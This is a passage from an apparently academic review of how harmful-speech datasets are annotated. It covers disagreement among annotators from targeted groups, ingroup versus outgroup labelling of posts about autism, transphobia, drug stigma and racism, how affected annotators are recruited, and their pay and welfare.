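First-hand experience is good evidence of how a word feels to the people it describes, but it can't settle whether autism is a disorder, or whether a sentence that calls it one belongs in the same category as a slur. The AUTALIC researchers decided this when they wrote the codebook. Even perfect agreement among their annotators would have shown only that they had learned the rule. Annotators who took longer to finish agreed less with the others (a correlation of −0.64), and the researchers suggest that those who finished soon after the orientation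 remembered it better. If so, some of the agreement came from the orientation rather than from shared experience.

### Settling disagreements in meetings

Lameiro and colleagues worked harder than most teams to reach agreement. They hired four trans and nonbinary annotators for TIDEs, their dataset of transphobic posts. The first author and one of the four annotators separately labelled each post as "transphobic" or "not transphobic", then met to resolve every difference.

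The researchers collected comments on videos by trans YouTubers, posts and comments from 25 Reddit forums, Tumblr posts with tags popular among feminists who exclude trans women, and Truth Social posts containing the word "transgender".

| Platform | Posts | Finally labelled transphobic | Annotators first disagreed | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 727 | 19% | 9% | 0.70 |
| Tumblr | 873 | 53% | 29% | 0.42 |
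| Truth Social | 990 | 86% | 10% | 0.59 |
| Reddit | 889 | 14% | 14% | 0.40 |
| All | 3,479 | 45% | 16% | 0.68 |

Lameiro and colleagues do not report a kappa, so the last column gives an estimate from their counts, assuming both annotators initially flagged about as many posts as the final labels do. The overall figure of 0.68 makes agreement look better than it was, because much of it comes from agreeing that most Truth Social posts are hostile and most Reddit posts are not. On Tumblr, where hostile posts are often subtle, the annotators disagreed about more than a quarter of the posts.

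The codebook lists common kinds of transphobia, and the researchers asked annotators to add to it and use their own judgement. The list includes misgendering, religious condemnation, wishing harm on trans people and coded phrases such as "41%", a joke about the suicide rate among trans people. It also includes concern about medical treatment for trans children and approval of laws that restrict trans people's rights. The label therefore covers both abuse and political opinions, as the "anti-immigrant" label does in the study of German TikTok comments. Trans people themselves would dispute some entries. The codebook treats "transsexual" as improper language, but some trans people, particularly older ones, use the word for themselves.

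In the meetings, the annotators resolved 543 disagreements, some of which depended on facts that the posts did not contain. One commenter couldn't understand why people called somebody a girl when "he looks like a guy". One annotator thought the commenter was misgendering a trans woman, while the other thought the commenter was defending a trans man against people who misgendered him. They couldn't find out who was right, but they agreed to label the comment transphobic because the commenter was judging a person's gender by appearance.

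Posts attacking men were also hard to label. One told women that males are "biologically incapable of emotional intelligence, love or empathy". It did not mention trans people, but some feminists who exclude trans women call them "males", which an outsider could easily miss. The team labelled the post transphobic, partly because of this usage and partly because the post treats character as a matter of biology. They acknowledged that the writer might have meant only cisgender men, and labelled some other posts attacking men "not transphobic".

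The researchers added notes such as "anti-queer" (16 posts) and "uninformed" (15 posts) to some of the hardest cases. The five kinds of note they list add up to 68, so at most one in eight of the disagreements has one. For the rest, someone using the final labels can't tell whether a post divided the annotators or seemed obvious to both. AUTALIC avoids this problem by including every annotator's label.

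The first author took part in every meeting, usually with someone the project had hired. Lameiro and colleagues do not report how often each side gave way. If the other annotators tended to defer, the final labels would mostly reflect the first author's threshold. This could have happened without either annotator noticing, and an outside observer could not detect it from the final labels.

How much this matters depends on how the labels are used. Lameiro and colleagues intend TIDEs mainly for tools that trans people choose to use, such as a browser extension that flags posts. A low threshold is reasonable for these tools because the people who might miss harmless posts chose the filter. A platform that removed the same posts for everyone would have to justify the definition to people who reject it.

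### What the classifier learned

Lameiro and colleagues used 80% of the posts to train a language model called DeBERTa and held back 10% to test it. Its precision was 0.89, meaning that annotators had labelled 89% of the posts it flagged as transphobic. Its recall was 0.74, meaning that it flagged 74% of the posts with that label. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

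This gives an F1 of 0.81. F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. For comparison, a program that flagged every post would have perfect recall and an F1 of about 0.62. A much simpler model that only counted words reached 0.77, and the best result from the Perspective API, a general toxicity classifier, was 0.74.

The word "transgender" was the simple model's strongest sign of transphobia. That isn't surprising, because the researchers had searched for this word on Truth Social, where 86% of the posts they collected were transphobic. This suggests that a model could do well partly by recognising where a post came from.

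When Lameiro and colleagues trained models on three platforms and tested them on the fourth, F1 fell to between 0.43 and 0.54. On Reddit, the model labelled 27% of posts correctly, while labelling every post "not transphobic" would have been correct for 86%. The problem lies in how the researchers collected the posts, so better annotators could not have prevented it.

Like a high kappa, a high F1 doesn't show that the annotators were right, only that the model reproduces their labels well.

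### When one label contains several questions

Annotators sometimes disagree because they have to answer several questions with one label. Zhang (2026), in *When Annotators Agree but Labels Disagree*, calls this the projection problem. Suppose somebody writes that climate change is real but that a carbon tax would ruin the economy, and the target is "climate change is a real concern". Annotators may all understand that the writer accepts the science and opposes the policy, but they will label the post "favour" if they give more weight to the science and "against" if they give more weight to the policy.

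To test this, Zhang had three graduate students label 60 texts on each of five targets. They gave each text one label for overall stance and one for each of three narrower dimensions. For school closures, the dimensions were health and safety, equity and access, and criticism of government policy. The dimensions had the same label options as overall stance, plus "not applicable." Zhang measured agreement with AC1.

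| Target | Overall label | Average of three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| School closures | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Climate change | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Anthony Fauci | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Abortion | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Joe Biden | 0.87 | 0.95 |

The annotators agreed more on each of the 15 dimensions than on the corresponding overall label. The gap was largest for school closures, which people can easily support for one reason and oppose for another, and smallest for Biden.

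But Zhang probably overstates the gap. The dimension scores leave out every "not applicable" answer. If one annotator thinks a text criticises government policy and another thinks it doesn't discuss policy at all, the dimension score doesn't count their disagreement, though it may still affect the overall label. Zhang also doesn't report whether annotators disagreed most about texts whose dimensions pointed in opposite directions, which would test the explanation more directly.

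The annotators in the six-round autism study seem to have had a similar problem. Rizvi and colleagues observed that some looked for slurs, some tried to work out who the writer was, and others considered how a sentence might affect autistic people. Two annotators could therefore understand a sentence the same way and still label it differently.

Agreement improved in that study when the researchers removed categories, whereas Zhang's annotators agreed more when they made extra judgements. Zhang's annotators answered several questions separately, but annotators in round 3 of the autism study still had to weigh everything at once and pick one of six labels, which gave them more boundaries to argue over than before.

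Round 5 of the autism study came closer to Zhang's approach, because annotators answered fixed questions and a formula combined the answers. But they agreed less than with a simple yes-or-no label. The formula should have removed any disagreement over how to weigh the answers, so the annotators probably answered the questions differently too, since more than half of the difficult sentences lacked necessary context that separate questions couldn't supply, such as who was speaking.

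Asking annotators separate questions about a comment can show why they disagree. For example, a parent might write, "Autism is a disease, and I'd do anything to cure my daughter." Two autistic annotators might agree that the comment treats autism as a disease, that it could hurt an autistic reader and that the parent means no harm, but still disagree about whether to label it anti-autistic. If a developer collects only that label, one annotator may look careless or biased. With the separate answers, the developer can see that they disagree about whether a hurtful remark counts when the writer means well. That is a question for whoever writes the codebook. If the annotators had instead disagreed about what "41%" meant, a glossary entry would be enough.

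## Do members of a targeted group label harm differently from other people?

They often do, sometimes flagging more content as harmful than other people and sometimes less. In one study, people who use drugs called far more posts stigmatising than other people did. In another, LGBTQ+ annotators flagged fewer posts about LGBTQ+ people than outsiders did. Researchers call annotators "ingroup" if they identify with the group an item targets and "outgroup" if they don't. Comparing the two is hard because members of a group also disagree a great deal with one another, as the autism studies found.

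### Stigma towards people who use drugs

In *Lived Experience Matters*, Giorgi, Bellew and colleagues (2024) collected 5,000 Reddit comments that mentioned drugs, then paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to label them. The workers first reported how often they had used substances for non-medical reasons in the past 30 days, and whether they knew anyone in treatment for a substance use disorder. After a short training on stigma, each worker read 20 comments. If a comment was about drugs, they recorded whether it contained stigmatising language. The researchers dropped workers who failed an attention check or didn't finish the task, which left 9,392 labels from 565 people.

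These workers called 65% of the comments stigmatising. That label was more common among workers who used substances (t = 48.4) and among those who knew someone in treatment (t = 16.4). Gender and race made no significant difference. A t statistic compares a difference with the variation expected by chance, so it depends on the number of labels as well as the size of the difference. Working back from the t statistics gives rates of roughly 80% for workers who used substances and 35% for those who didn't, and about 70% and 54% for those who did and didn't know someone in treatment. The t statistics probably overstate the certainty, because they seem to treat every label as independent although each worker supplied up to 20.

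Before training a model, Giorgi and colleagues removed 165 workers who had called at least 95% of their comments stigmatising. Comparing the sample before and after the removal shows that 157 of them had reported using substances. This means that 43% of substance users flagged almost every comment, compared with 4% of non-users. By the same rough calculation, the remaining users flagged about 60% of comments and the remaining non-users about 30%, so the removed workers account for only part of the difference.

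The researchers believe the 165 were sincere because they had passed the attention check and did not say that every comment was about drugs. They also argue that careless workers would have been spread evenly across groups, not concentrated among users. This last argument is weak because someone who clicks through a survey carelessly may also report drug use and a friend in treatment, and would then count as a substance user who sees stigma everywhere. About 65% of the workers reported recent use, compared with 22% of Americans aged 12 or older, according to the paper. Mechanical Turk workers may really use more drugs than other people, but careless answers could account for some of the difference.

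If users had recognised insults that other people miss, they should have agreed about which comments were insulting. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.09 among users, against 0.31 among non-users. Users flagged more comments, but one user's choices said little about another's. This looks more like a low and variable threshold, or careless answers, than shared knowledge. (The questions about drug use also came before the labelling, which may have reminded some workers of times when people had looked down on them.)

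Giorgi and colleagues then used a method called jury learning to model the annotators. The model predicts how each of the remaining 400 workers would label a comment, given the comment's text, the worker's background and which worker is labeling it. A developer can assemble 12 simulated jurors with any mix of backgrounds and take a majority vote.

The researchers scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.59 using only the text, 0.64 with workers' backgrounds added, and 0.69 with information about which individual was labelling added as well. A much simpler model that used word counts and workers' backgrounds reached 0.67.

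When the researchers put more users on the simulated juries, the juries called more comments stigmatising. The model had learned this pattern from the original labels, so the result isn't further evidence that users are right. Both kinds of jury tended to flag comments containing "addicts", "dealers" or "they". The words most associated with comments that only juries of users flagged included "weed", "coke", "acid" and "I". None of these is a coded insult. Of the comments containing "acid" that the researchers had checked by hand, only 41% used it to mean the drug.

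### Missed harm and amplified harm

Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, made a broader comparison, covering eight groups. They took 2,520 short posts and had GPT-4o write hostile and friendly Reddit conversations around each one. Dropping the unrealistic conversations left 4,302, for a total of 6,822 items. They recruited 828 annotators in the United States, who gave about 40,000 ratings from 1 (benign) to 5 (extremely toxic). Three ingroup and three outgroup annotators rated each item, and the researchers counted scores above 3 as toxic.

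The ingroup and outgroup labels differed on 27.5% of items. Suvarna and colleagues call an item "missed harm" if only the ingroup labels it toxic, and "amplified harm" if only the outgroup does. Both names are accurate only if the ingroup's label is correct. The table shows the percentage of items with each kind of disagreement.

| Group the post is about | Missed, post alone | Amplified, post alone | Missed, with conversation | Amplified, with conversation |
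|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 19.6 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 9.8 |
| Black | 6.1 | 28.3 | 17.1 | 13.3 |
| Jewish | 8.7 | 16.5 | 13.7 | 16.1 |
| Latino | 15.2 | 14.2 | 18.7 | 10.0 |
| LGBTQ+ | 13.4 | 21.7 | 10.5 | 29.6 |
| Mexican | 8.9 | 10.1 | 14.0 | 14.6 |
| Muslim | 9.3 | 12.3 | 21.2 | 9.9 |
| Women | 4.0 | 13.1 | 10.6 | 15.9 |
| Average | 10.7 | 15.2 | 14.3 | 14.9 |

When annotators saw only the post, outsiders flagged more posts overall than members of the targeted group did, but fewer posts about Asian people. When annotators saw the post within a conversation, the overall difference almost vanished, and the differences for some groups reversed. Outsiders were much more likely than Black annotators to flag isolated posts about Black people, but slightly less likely to flag them within a conversation. For posts about Muslims, a small difference reversed and became large. Outsiders flagged clearly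 more in both conditions only for posts about LGBTQ+ people and posts about women.

Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans have become more sensitive about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jews, and that people outside these groups therefore overestimate the harm. That may be true, but they did not test it.

Some of the 27.5% disagreement would arise between any two groups of three annotators. Agreement between annotators (alpha) ranged from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women, and about 40% of items were toxic. By a rough calculation, two random trios from a single population with that much agreement would disagree on 18% to 26% of items. The overall figure is therefore weak evidence that ingroup and outgroup annotators see harm differently.

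The imbalance between missed and amplified harm is better evidence, because random disagreement should split about evenly between them. This imbalance is clear for isolated posts about Black people (28.3% missed against 6.1% amplified) and Asian people (5.4% against 19.6%), and for posts about LGBTQ+ people shown with a conversation. Posts about Mexican people show little sign of it. An even split could still hide real differences that cancel out, if ingroup annotators catch some insults that outsiders miss and forgive some remarks that outsiders condemn.

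### Coded hostility and reclaimed words

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues had three pools of American raters label the same 25,500 comments from news sites. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the control pool was neither. Five people from each pool rated each comment.

One commenter pretended to think that a crime story had accidentally left out that "the killer was black and the victims were white". All five African American raters called this toxic, and none of the control raters did. The comment is hostile because it hints that journalists cover up crimes by Black people, though it contains no insult. A reader who has often heard that hint will notice it more easily.

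Control raters also saw hostility where there was probably none. All five flagged a sarcastic remark that a suspect was "not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist", which mocks prejudice against brown people. None of the African American raters flagged it. Four control raters flagged the comment "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family", but no LGBTQ rater did.

Goyal and colleagues picked these examples from the 100 comments with the largest differences, so the examples don't show how often such mistakes happen. Superior knowledge doesn't explain every disagreement. Four control raters and no African American raters flagged a comment saying that "White South Africans would rather die than share power". Nobody needs special experience to see that this generalises about a race. The African American raters may have considered it a fair point about the legacy of colonialism,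 which the comment mentions, or they may have a higher threshold for remarks about white people.

In-group talk is easiest to misread when it contains a slur. Members of a targeted group sometimes reclaim a slur by using it without contempt, often with pride, as many people now do with "queer". Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, studied this with 109 templates based on tweets by non-binary users. They replaced the slur in each tweet with other slurs. Two of six transgender and non-binary annotators judged each version, once as if a member of the group named by the slur had written it and once as if an outsider had.

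The annotators considered 15.5% of the posts harmful if the author was a member of the targeted group and 82.4% if the author was an outsider. Much of this gap follows from the instructions. Under the study's definition, using a slur pejoratively, attacking a minority or stereotyping it counts as harmful only when an outsider does it. Causing someone to fear injury and defending an oppressive system count as harmful whoever the author is.

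The annotators still had to use some judgement. They were more likely to object to members who used a slur about somebody else, and less likely to object to outsiders who were quoting a slur or arguing against its use. They also agreed more about members' posts (a kappa of 0.80) than about outsiders' posts (0.60), although the researchers had removed 88 cases where one annotator saw harm and the other did not.

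Dorn and colleagues had no outgroup annotators, so their study shows that the author's identity matters to gender-queer readers but doesn't show that other readers would ignore it. Some posts reveal who wrote them. One joke includes the phrase "some of us are actually really dumb", and any attentive reader can see that "us" includes the writer.

Automatic classifiers did ignore such clues. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, no information about the author, it found 97% of the tweets that annotators considered harmful even when a group member wrote them. But only 18% of the tweets it flagged were harmful by that standard. Among tweets clearly written by members, the share fell to 5%. These figures probably exaggerate the problem on ordinary tweets, because the researchers chose tweets that another classifier, Detoxify, rated as highly toxic. But they show that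 a system can flag many harmless tweets if it treats any slur as sufficient evidence of harm.

### How much of the difference comes from identity?

Across all the comments in Goyal and colleagues' dataset, the differences between rater pools nearly cancel out. The odds of a control rater calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of an LGBTQ rater. If LGBTQ raters had flagged 20% of comments, control raters would have flagged about 19.3%. The control and African American pools did not differ significantly in their toxicity ratings. The largest gap was on threats, where a control rater's odds were 0.714 times an African American rater's. Yet on about one comment in eight, the average toxicity ratings of the control pool and either of the other two differed by at least a point on a four-point scale. In these cases, the control pool's rating was higher about as often as it was lower, so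 overall averages can hide how much the choice of raters affects the labels on individual comments.

Averages can also mislead if one group happens to contain stricter people. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, tried to separate strictness from the content of a comment. They used about 50,000 social media comments that 10,000 annotators had rated on ten aspects of hate speech, such as insult and dehumanisation. Their model gives the odds of an annotator choosing one rating, *k*, over the rating just below it:

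log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k.

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how much hatefulness the question requires (a question about genocide requires more than a question about disrespect), α is the annotator's threshold and τ_k is the difficulty of that step on the scale. If one annotator is equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring ratings for a comment, another annotator whose α is one unit higher would choose the upper rating only 27% of the time.

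Sachdeva and colleagues found that annotators tended to give higher ratings to comments about their own racial group, after allowing for how hateful each comment was. This fits the idea that outsiders miss harm, but it doesn't fit Suvarna and colleagues' results for isolated posts about Black people. The two studies used different comments and asked different questions, so each result may be correct for its own material.

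Sachdeva and colleagues call the pattern "sensitivity" because "bias" would imply that a correct label exists. However, they welcome sensitivity that protects marginalised groups and reject sensitivity that reinforces white supremacy. Many people would share that preference, but it means judging ratings by whom they help, and a rating that helps a marginalised group can still be based on a misreading of the comment.

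Annotators differ so much from one another that researchers running a small study can easily mistake individual differences for group differences. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, asked ten people to label the same 3,000 comments about immigration. One called 379 of them racist and another called 1,575 racist. If the three strictest annotators had happened to be immigrants and the three most lenient had not, the two groups' labels would have differed greatly even if being an immigrant had no effect on labeling. The researchers' model grouped the annotators by their labels alone into two clusters, which disagreed mostly about politically charged language.

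Some of the apparent differences between identity groups may be due to attitudes. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) describes a model trained to identify which group a comment targets and predict how members of that group would rate it. Adding information about annotators' backgrounds and opinions reduced the model's average error in predicting the group's mean rating from 0.76 to 0.59 points.

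In one study, whether an annotator thought toxic posts were a problem was about as useful as race for predicting their individual ratings, with average errors of 0.87 and 0.88 points. But the comment's text alone gave an error of 0.88, so neither fact helped much by itself. Combining both with the annotator's social media use reduced the error to 0.79. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues similarly examined annotators' views on free speech and race alongside their identities. A project that recruits by identity may therefore be selecting partly for opinions, which it could ask about directly.

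### Is the ingroup's label more accurate?

Fleisig and colleagues give two reasons for deferring to members of the targeted group: they are the people most affected, and they probably have the most relevant experience of the harms their group faces. Being affected may entitle people to a say in what counts as harm even if they know no more than anyone else, but only better knowledge would make their labels more accurate. Fleisig and colleagues accept that better information explains only some of the disagreement between annotators.

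Suvarna and colleagues go further and recommend ingroup labels as the gold standard. They treated the ingroup's score as correct throughout, including when they evaluated the classifiers they trained. This counted outsiders as wrong whenever the two groups disagreed, so the study could not have shown that the ingroup was mistaken.

Their posts are also poorly suited to testing who understands a comment better, because they came from Toxigen, a collection of texts that a language model generated about minority groups. Researchers can sometimes find out what the writer of a real post meant by asking or by reading their other posts, but they can't do this with a synthetic post. An ingroup annotator's knowledge may still help, since a language model can reproduce coded insults. But these posts can't include genuine reclaimed language, because no member of the group wrote them. The conversations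 were also synthetic, written by GPT-4o, so the changes in the table reflect a model's imitation of how people argue on Reddit.

The wording of the question gave ingroup annotators a further advantage. For posts about LGBTQ+ people, annotators rated how toxic, offensive or harmful the comment was "to the lgbtq+ community". One post reads, "lesbian is a sexual identity, not a sexual behavior." A lesbian annotator can consult her own reaction, while a straight annotator has to guess how lesbians would react and may give a high rating to be safe, even if the post seems harmless to him. Some amplified harm may therefore come from outsiders misjudging other people's feelings rather than having a lower threshold for harm themselves.

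That is still useful to a company whose staff try to predict what will offend people unlike themselves. But it doesn't show that outsiders would be worse at deciding whether a post breaks a written rule. Ingroup annotators were also guessing to some extent, since the question was about a whole community. The Jewish annotators were 90% men and the Black annotators were 97% Christian, so three people from either pool may not react as the wider group would.

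Researchers can test whether outsiders lack knowledge by supplying it and seeing if their labels change. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment in which annotators were less likely to call African American English offensive after learning that a text was in that dialect or that its author was probably Black. Some may have realised they had misread ordinary speech as rude, while others may just have become wary of criticising a Black writer. Researchers could try something similar with the comment about the Black killer and the white victims. If control raters changed their labels once someone explained the hint about journalists, a glossary entry might be enough, as with "41%". If they didn't, the disagreement would be about the threshold.

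## Who counts as affected, and how are such annotators recruited and protected?

Researchers who want labels from affected people need a rule for deciding who qualifies, and any simple rule will misclassify some people. For posts about immigration, *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) counted people who had moved to their country of residence as having relevant experience, and people born there as lacking it. Under this rule, an American accountant who took a job in Toronto would qualify, but a woman born in Toronto to Somali refugees would not, even if strangers had been telling her to go home since she was a child.

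Researchers have little guidance on how to better decide who counts as affected. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) points out that research on participation in AI often focuses more on how people take part than on who they are. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 AI projects that involved people from outside the development team. Researchers usually started the recruitment themselves, mostly through organisations, social media, advertisements and events, and left many details of the process unrecorded. They tended to recruit the system's future users or people who would label data. Some left out affected people who were hard to reach, such as the patients of health workers who would use a tool.

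### Three routes to affected annotators

Munir and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Lameiro and colleagues hired annotators directly for TIDEs, the dataset of transphobic posts. In *ALTO*, Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026) worked with civil society organisations in Jordan, Kenya, Benin and Nigeria to label online abuse of women in Levantine Arabic, Swahili and African French.

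| Route | What the researchers relied on | Affected annotators | People this probably missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on Prolific (Munir and colleagues) | Answers in workers' profiles | 52, across three topics | Anyone without an account, fluent English or a high approval rate |
| Direct hiring (Lameiro and colleagues) | A meeting about online transphobia | 4 | Trans people who avoid transphobic posts |
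| Partner organisations (Zhang and colleagues) | Ties to the organisation, language and region | 9 women, across three languages | Women outside the organisations' networks, and other gender minorities |

A filter is quick and brings in the most people, but it can only use categories that the website already records. Munir and colleagues also asked participants about their connection to the topic, and the answers matched the filter for 97 of the 104 participants. This suggests that people answered consistently, but someone could give the same false answer twice. All seven mismatches were people who were recruited for their lack of relevant experience but said they had some. Five were among the 12 recruited this way for posts about religion.

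The categories can also be too broad for the posts. The 12 people with "relevant experience" of religion were six Muslims, three Hindus and three Buddhists. Several of the posts were plainly about Muslims, including a complaint about workplaces that accommodate people who pray five times a day. A Buddhist may know what it is like to belong to a religious minority without knowing how people talk about Islam.

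In a meeting, researchers can find out what a candidate knows, for example by asking what a coded phrase means. But they may also favour candidates who share their view of what is harmful, as OpenAI's screening did by rewarding agreement with its researchers. Familiarity with online transphobia is also an awkward criterion. Lameiro and colleagues note that some trans people stay off certain platforms to avoid it. These people may be among the worst affected yet know little about the latest euphemisms.

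Partner organisations can vouch for experience that annotators' profiles don't record. Most of ALTO's annotators were members of the partner organisations or consultants to them, and the expert who settled disagreements in each language had researched gendered disinformation. The partners also chose search terms and ran tip lines on WhatsApp, Telegram and Facebook Messenger, where the public could forward abuse. The public used the tip lines unevenly, so the researchers added posts from X.

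Nearly 500 million people use the three languages, but the paper describes only nine annotators. All nine had university degrees, and the seven whose ages the paper gives were between 25 and 35. All four Swahili annotators came from Kenya. Older women, women with less schooling and Swahili speakers in Tanzania might recognise different insults.

Even so, the labels were useful for training classifiers. Zhang and colleagues combined them with older datasets to train one for each language. On ALTO posts held back from training, F1 was 0.82 for Arabic (against 0.73 for the best existing system), 0.74 for French (against 0.68) and 0.68 for Swahili (against 0.52). But the Swahili classifier wrongly flagged 66% of the harmless posts about women or gender minorities, against 19% for the best existing system. In French, the new classifiers flagged a post whose writer complained that a man had taken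 her for a "go facile", African French slang for an easy girl. The annotators understood that she was reclaiming the phrase, but the classifiers had not learned to recognise this.

### Does experience need prompting?

Recruiting annotators by identity assumes that they will draw on their experience when they label. Munir and colleagues suspected that the usual routine of reading a post, picking a category and moving on discourages this. They designed a conversational method, AXLE, to bring relevant experience to mind before annotators label.

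They tested it on 30 artificial posts, ten each about immigration, religion and gender. Every post had to sound like ordinary opinion, contain no slurs and echo language that circulates in exclusionary groups. It also had to be something a person with relevant experience might understand differently. One example is "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable."

The filter classed 52 of the 104 annotators as having relevant experience and the other 52 as not having it. In each half, 30 people talked with a chatbot before labelling, and 22 went straight to the posts. Those in the chatbot group first read a short story about a public dispute, such as an angry meeting over housing for undocumented migrants. The chatbot then asked them about their own lives, over about five exchanges. It had instructions to cover seven subjects, including class, language and ethnicity,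 without listing them. A language model turned each person's answers into a first-person account, which they reviewed and could reread while labelling.

Everyone labelled the ten posts on one topic, which produced 1,040 labels. They rated each post from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful), explained the rating in at least 50 words and recorded how relevant their identity or experience felt.

| Average harm rating | No conversation | Conversation |
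|---|---|---|
| Recruited for relevant experience | 2.88 | 3.16 |
| Recruited for lack of it | 2.68 | 3.08 |
| Everyone | 2.78 | 3.12 |

The conversation raised harm ratings by about a third of a point (p = .029, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time). Recruiting people for relevant experience made no significant difference (p = .61), although these people felt the posts were more relevant to them. Experience may still matter, because the filter was crude and a study with 52 people on each side could easily miss a real difference of a few tenths of a point.

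The conversation also lowered agreement, with Krippendorff's alpha falling from 0.111 to 0.066. Both values are close to chance, as one would expect for posts chosen to divide people. The fall came from the religion and gender posts, which only 12 people labelled in each condition. Agreement rose slightly for immigration, the topic with the most annotators.

Munir and colleagues welcome the lower agreement because they want labels to reflect the range of people's views. They also take it as evidence against a demand effect, in which participants give the answers they think researchers want. If participants had all reported more harm to please the researchers, their labels should have become more alike.

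This argument is strongest for posts only about gender, where the average rating barely changed but the ratings became more spread out. On posts only about religion, the average rose from 2.53 to 3.33 with little change in spread, which is consistent with a demand effect. A demand effect could also lower agreement, because some people are more eager to please than others.

The effect was larger among people recruited for their lack of relevant experience (0.40 points, against 0.28 for the others), but with groups this small, the difference could easily be chance. The researchers also studied the written explanations of 24 participants. Among those recruited for lack of experience, the share of explanations that mentioned some aspect of their lives rose from 10% to 48%. Often this was not the aspect the researchers had screened them on. For example, some people judging posts about gender wrote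 about class or the region where they grew up.

Munir and colleagues conclude that everyone has a social position that can affect their labels, depending on whether the task brings it to mind. If they are right, there is less reason to think that the conversation brings out special knowledge of a harm. Someone who has just talked about growing up poor has learned nothing new about how people use a slogan about immigrants. If they then rate the slogan as more harmful, the more likely explanation is that their threshold for calling something harmful has fallen. Because the posts have no agreed correct labels, the experiment can't show whether the conversation made anyone's judgement more accurate.

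Some participants may have learned what kind of explanation the researchers wanted. In the sample of explanations, two of the 12 people who had the conversation ended all ten of their explanations with the same sentence. The researchers also checked 12 of the language model's accounts against the conversations, and five contained something the participant's answers did not support. Annotators may therefore have been responding partly to the model's version of their lives.

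Munir and colleagues call the study preliminary and treat its effects as an upper bound, because they deliberately made the posts hard to judge. They also warn that anyone could use such a conversation to manufacture the labels they want. They think the lower agreement offers some protection, but it offers little, because the share of "clearly harmful" ratings still rose from 9.5% to 17.3%. Developers could use labels like these to get a stricter filter, or presumably get a laxer one by having the chatbot ask annotators about times someone unfairly accused them of prejudice.

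### Recording identity with each label

In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to record which parts of their identity affected each judgement. Thirty Prolific workers first described their ethnicity, gender and abilities or disabilities, and how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for skincare. Afterwards they highlighted the passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged them with relevant parts of their identity and explained why.

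One Black woman tagged her gender for the job advertisement and her ethnicity for the skincare advertisement. A recruitment form would have recorded her gender and ethnicity, but not which one mattered in each case. Another woman first called the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its demand for native English speakers could exclude fluent non-native speakers.

The tags were not always accurate. The same woman wrote that the skincare advertisement might make people on low incomes feel excluded, but tagged the passage with her gender. The study also had no comparison group, and everyone was told to look for a connection with their identity. Some annotators may have made their judgement for other reasons and found a connection afterwards.

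To avoid influencing the labels, a project could wait until annotators have finished labelling to ask about their connection to the topic. Munir and colleagues did this with their comparison group.

### Pay, distress and privacy

Lameiro and colleagues paid their annotators $20 an hour. Munir and colleagues paid their Prolific workers 15 to 20 Canadian dollars an hour, and Arzberger and colleagues paid theirs £9. Zhang and colleagues included the annotators' pay in the money they gave the partner organisations, which makes it harder for outsiders to see what each woman earned.

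A community organisation, rather than the researchers, may set a low rate of pay. Damon, Callon and colleagues (2017), in *Community-based participatory research in a heavily researched inner city neighbourhood*, interviewed 14 people who use drugs about working as "peer researchers" in Vancouver. The team hired a peer researcher through a local organisation of drug users, whose board set the pay at $7 an hour to match what its other members received for similar work. Paying more would have meant overruling an organisation run by drug users, though outsiders might reasonably call the rate exploitative.

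Annotators also have to read material that may hurt them. Before hiring anyone for TIDEs, Lameiro and colleagues discussed how the work might affect the person's well-being and explained that annotators could stop at any time without penalty. They encouraged them to take breaks and spread the work over several sessions, checked in often, and treated them as part of the research team. They put the annotators' safety and comfort ahead of data quality.

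Zhang and colleagues required annotators to complete training before labelling. A researcher who studies content moderation taught them to recognise signs of trauma, limit their exposure while working and look after themselves. The team also reduced the reading by using active learning, in which a model selects the posts whose labels would improve it most. The annotators labelled 3,022 of about 19,000 posts. However, the selected posts tended to be ones the model classified with low confidence, so they may have been harder to judge than average.

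These precautions seem sensible, but neither team compared annotators with and without them, so it is unclear how much distress they prevented. The right to stop also offers less protection to someone who needs the money. In the Vancouver neighbourhood that Damon and colleagues studied, research was so common that residents relied on it for extra income, as they did on street vending and begging.

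Asking annotators about their lives adds another burden. Several participants in Munir and colleagues' study disclosed discrimination, religious hostility or insecure immigration status. The researchers report that they did not press people who gave thin answers about sensitive subjects. But the chatbot had instructions to ask for a specific moment, memory or example whenever an answer was 12 words or fewer. A short answer may be a polite way of declining to say more, and a chatbot following those instructions would ask again anyway.

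Some of Arzberger and colleagues' participants found the questions upsetting too. One man became emotional when he remembered trying to fit in as a child, and a white woman felt guilty about her advantages. Others gave one- or two-word answers. The researchers interpret some of these as deliberate withdrawal, though haste could equally explain them.

Describing a small group of annotators in detail can also reveal who they are. Kim and colleagues want researchers to document recruitment more fully, and ALTO's description of its annotators helps readers judge whose views the labels reflect. But it gives the nationalities, education and, in most cases, age ranges of two to four women per language, and it names partner organisations. Colleagues could probably identify some of them, and so might people who want to harass women for labelling abuse. Publishing each annotator's labels would increase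 the risk.

### What community organisations say about their partners

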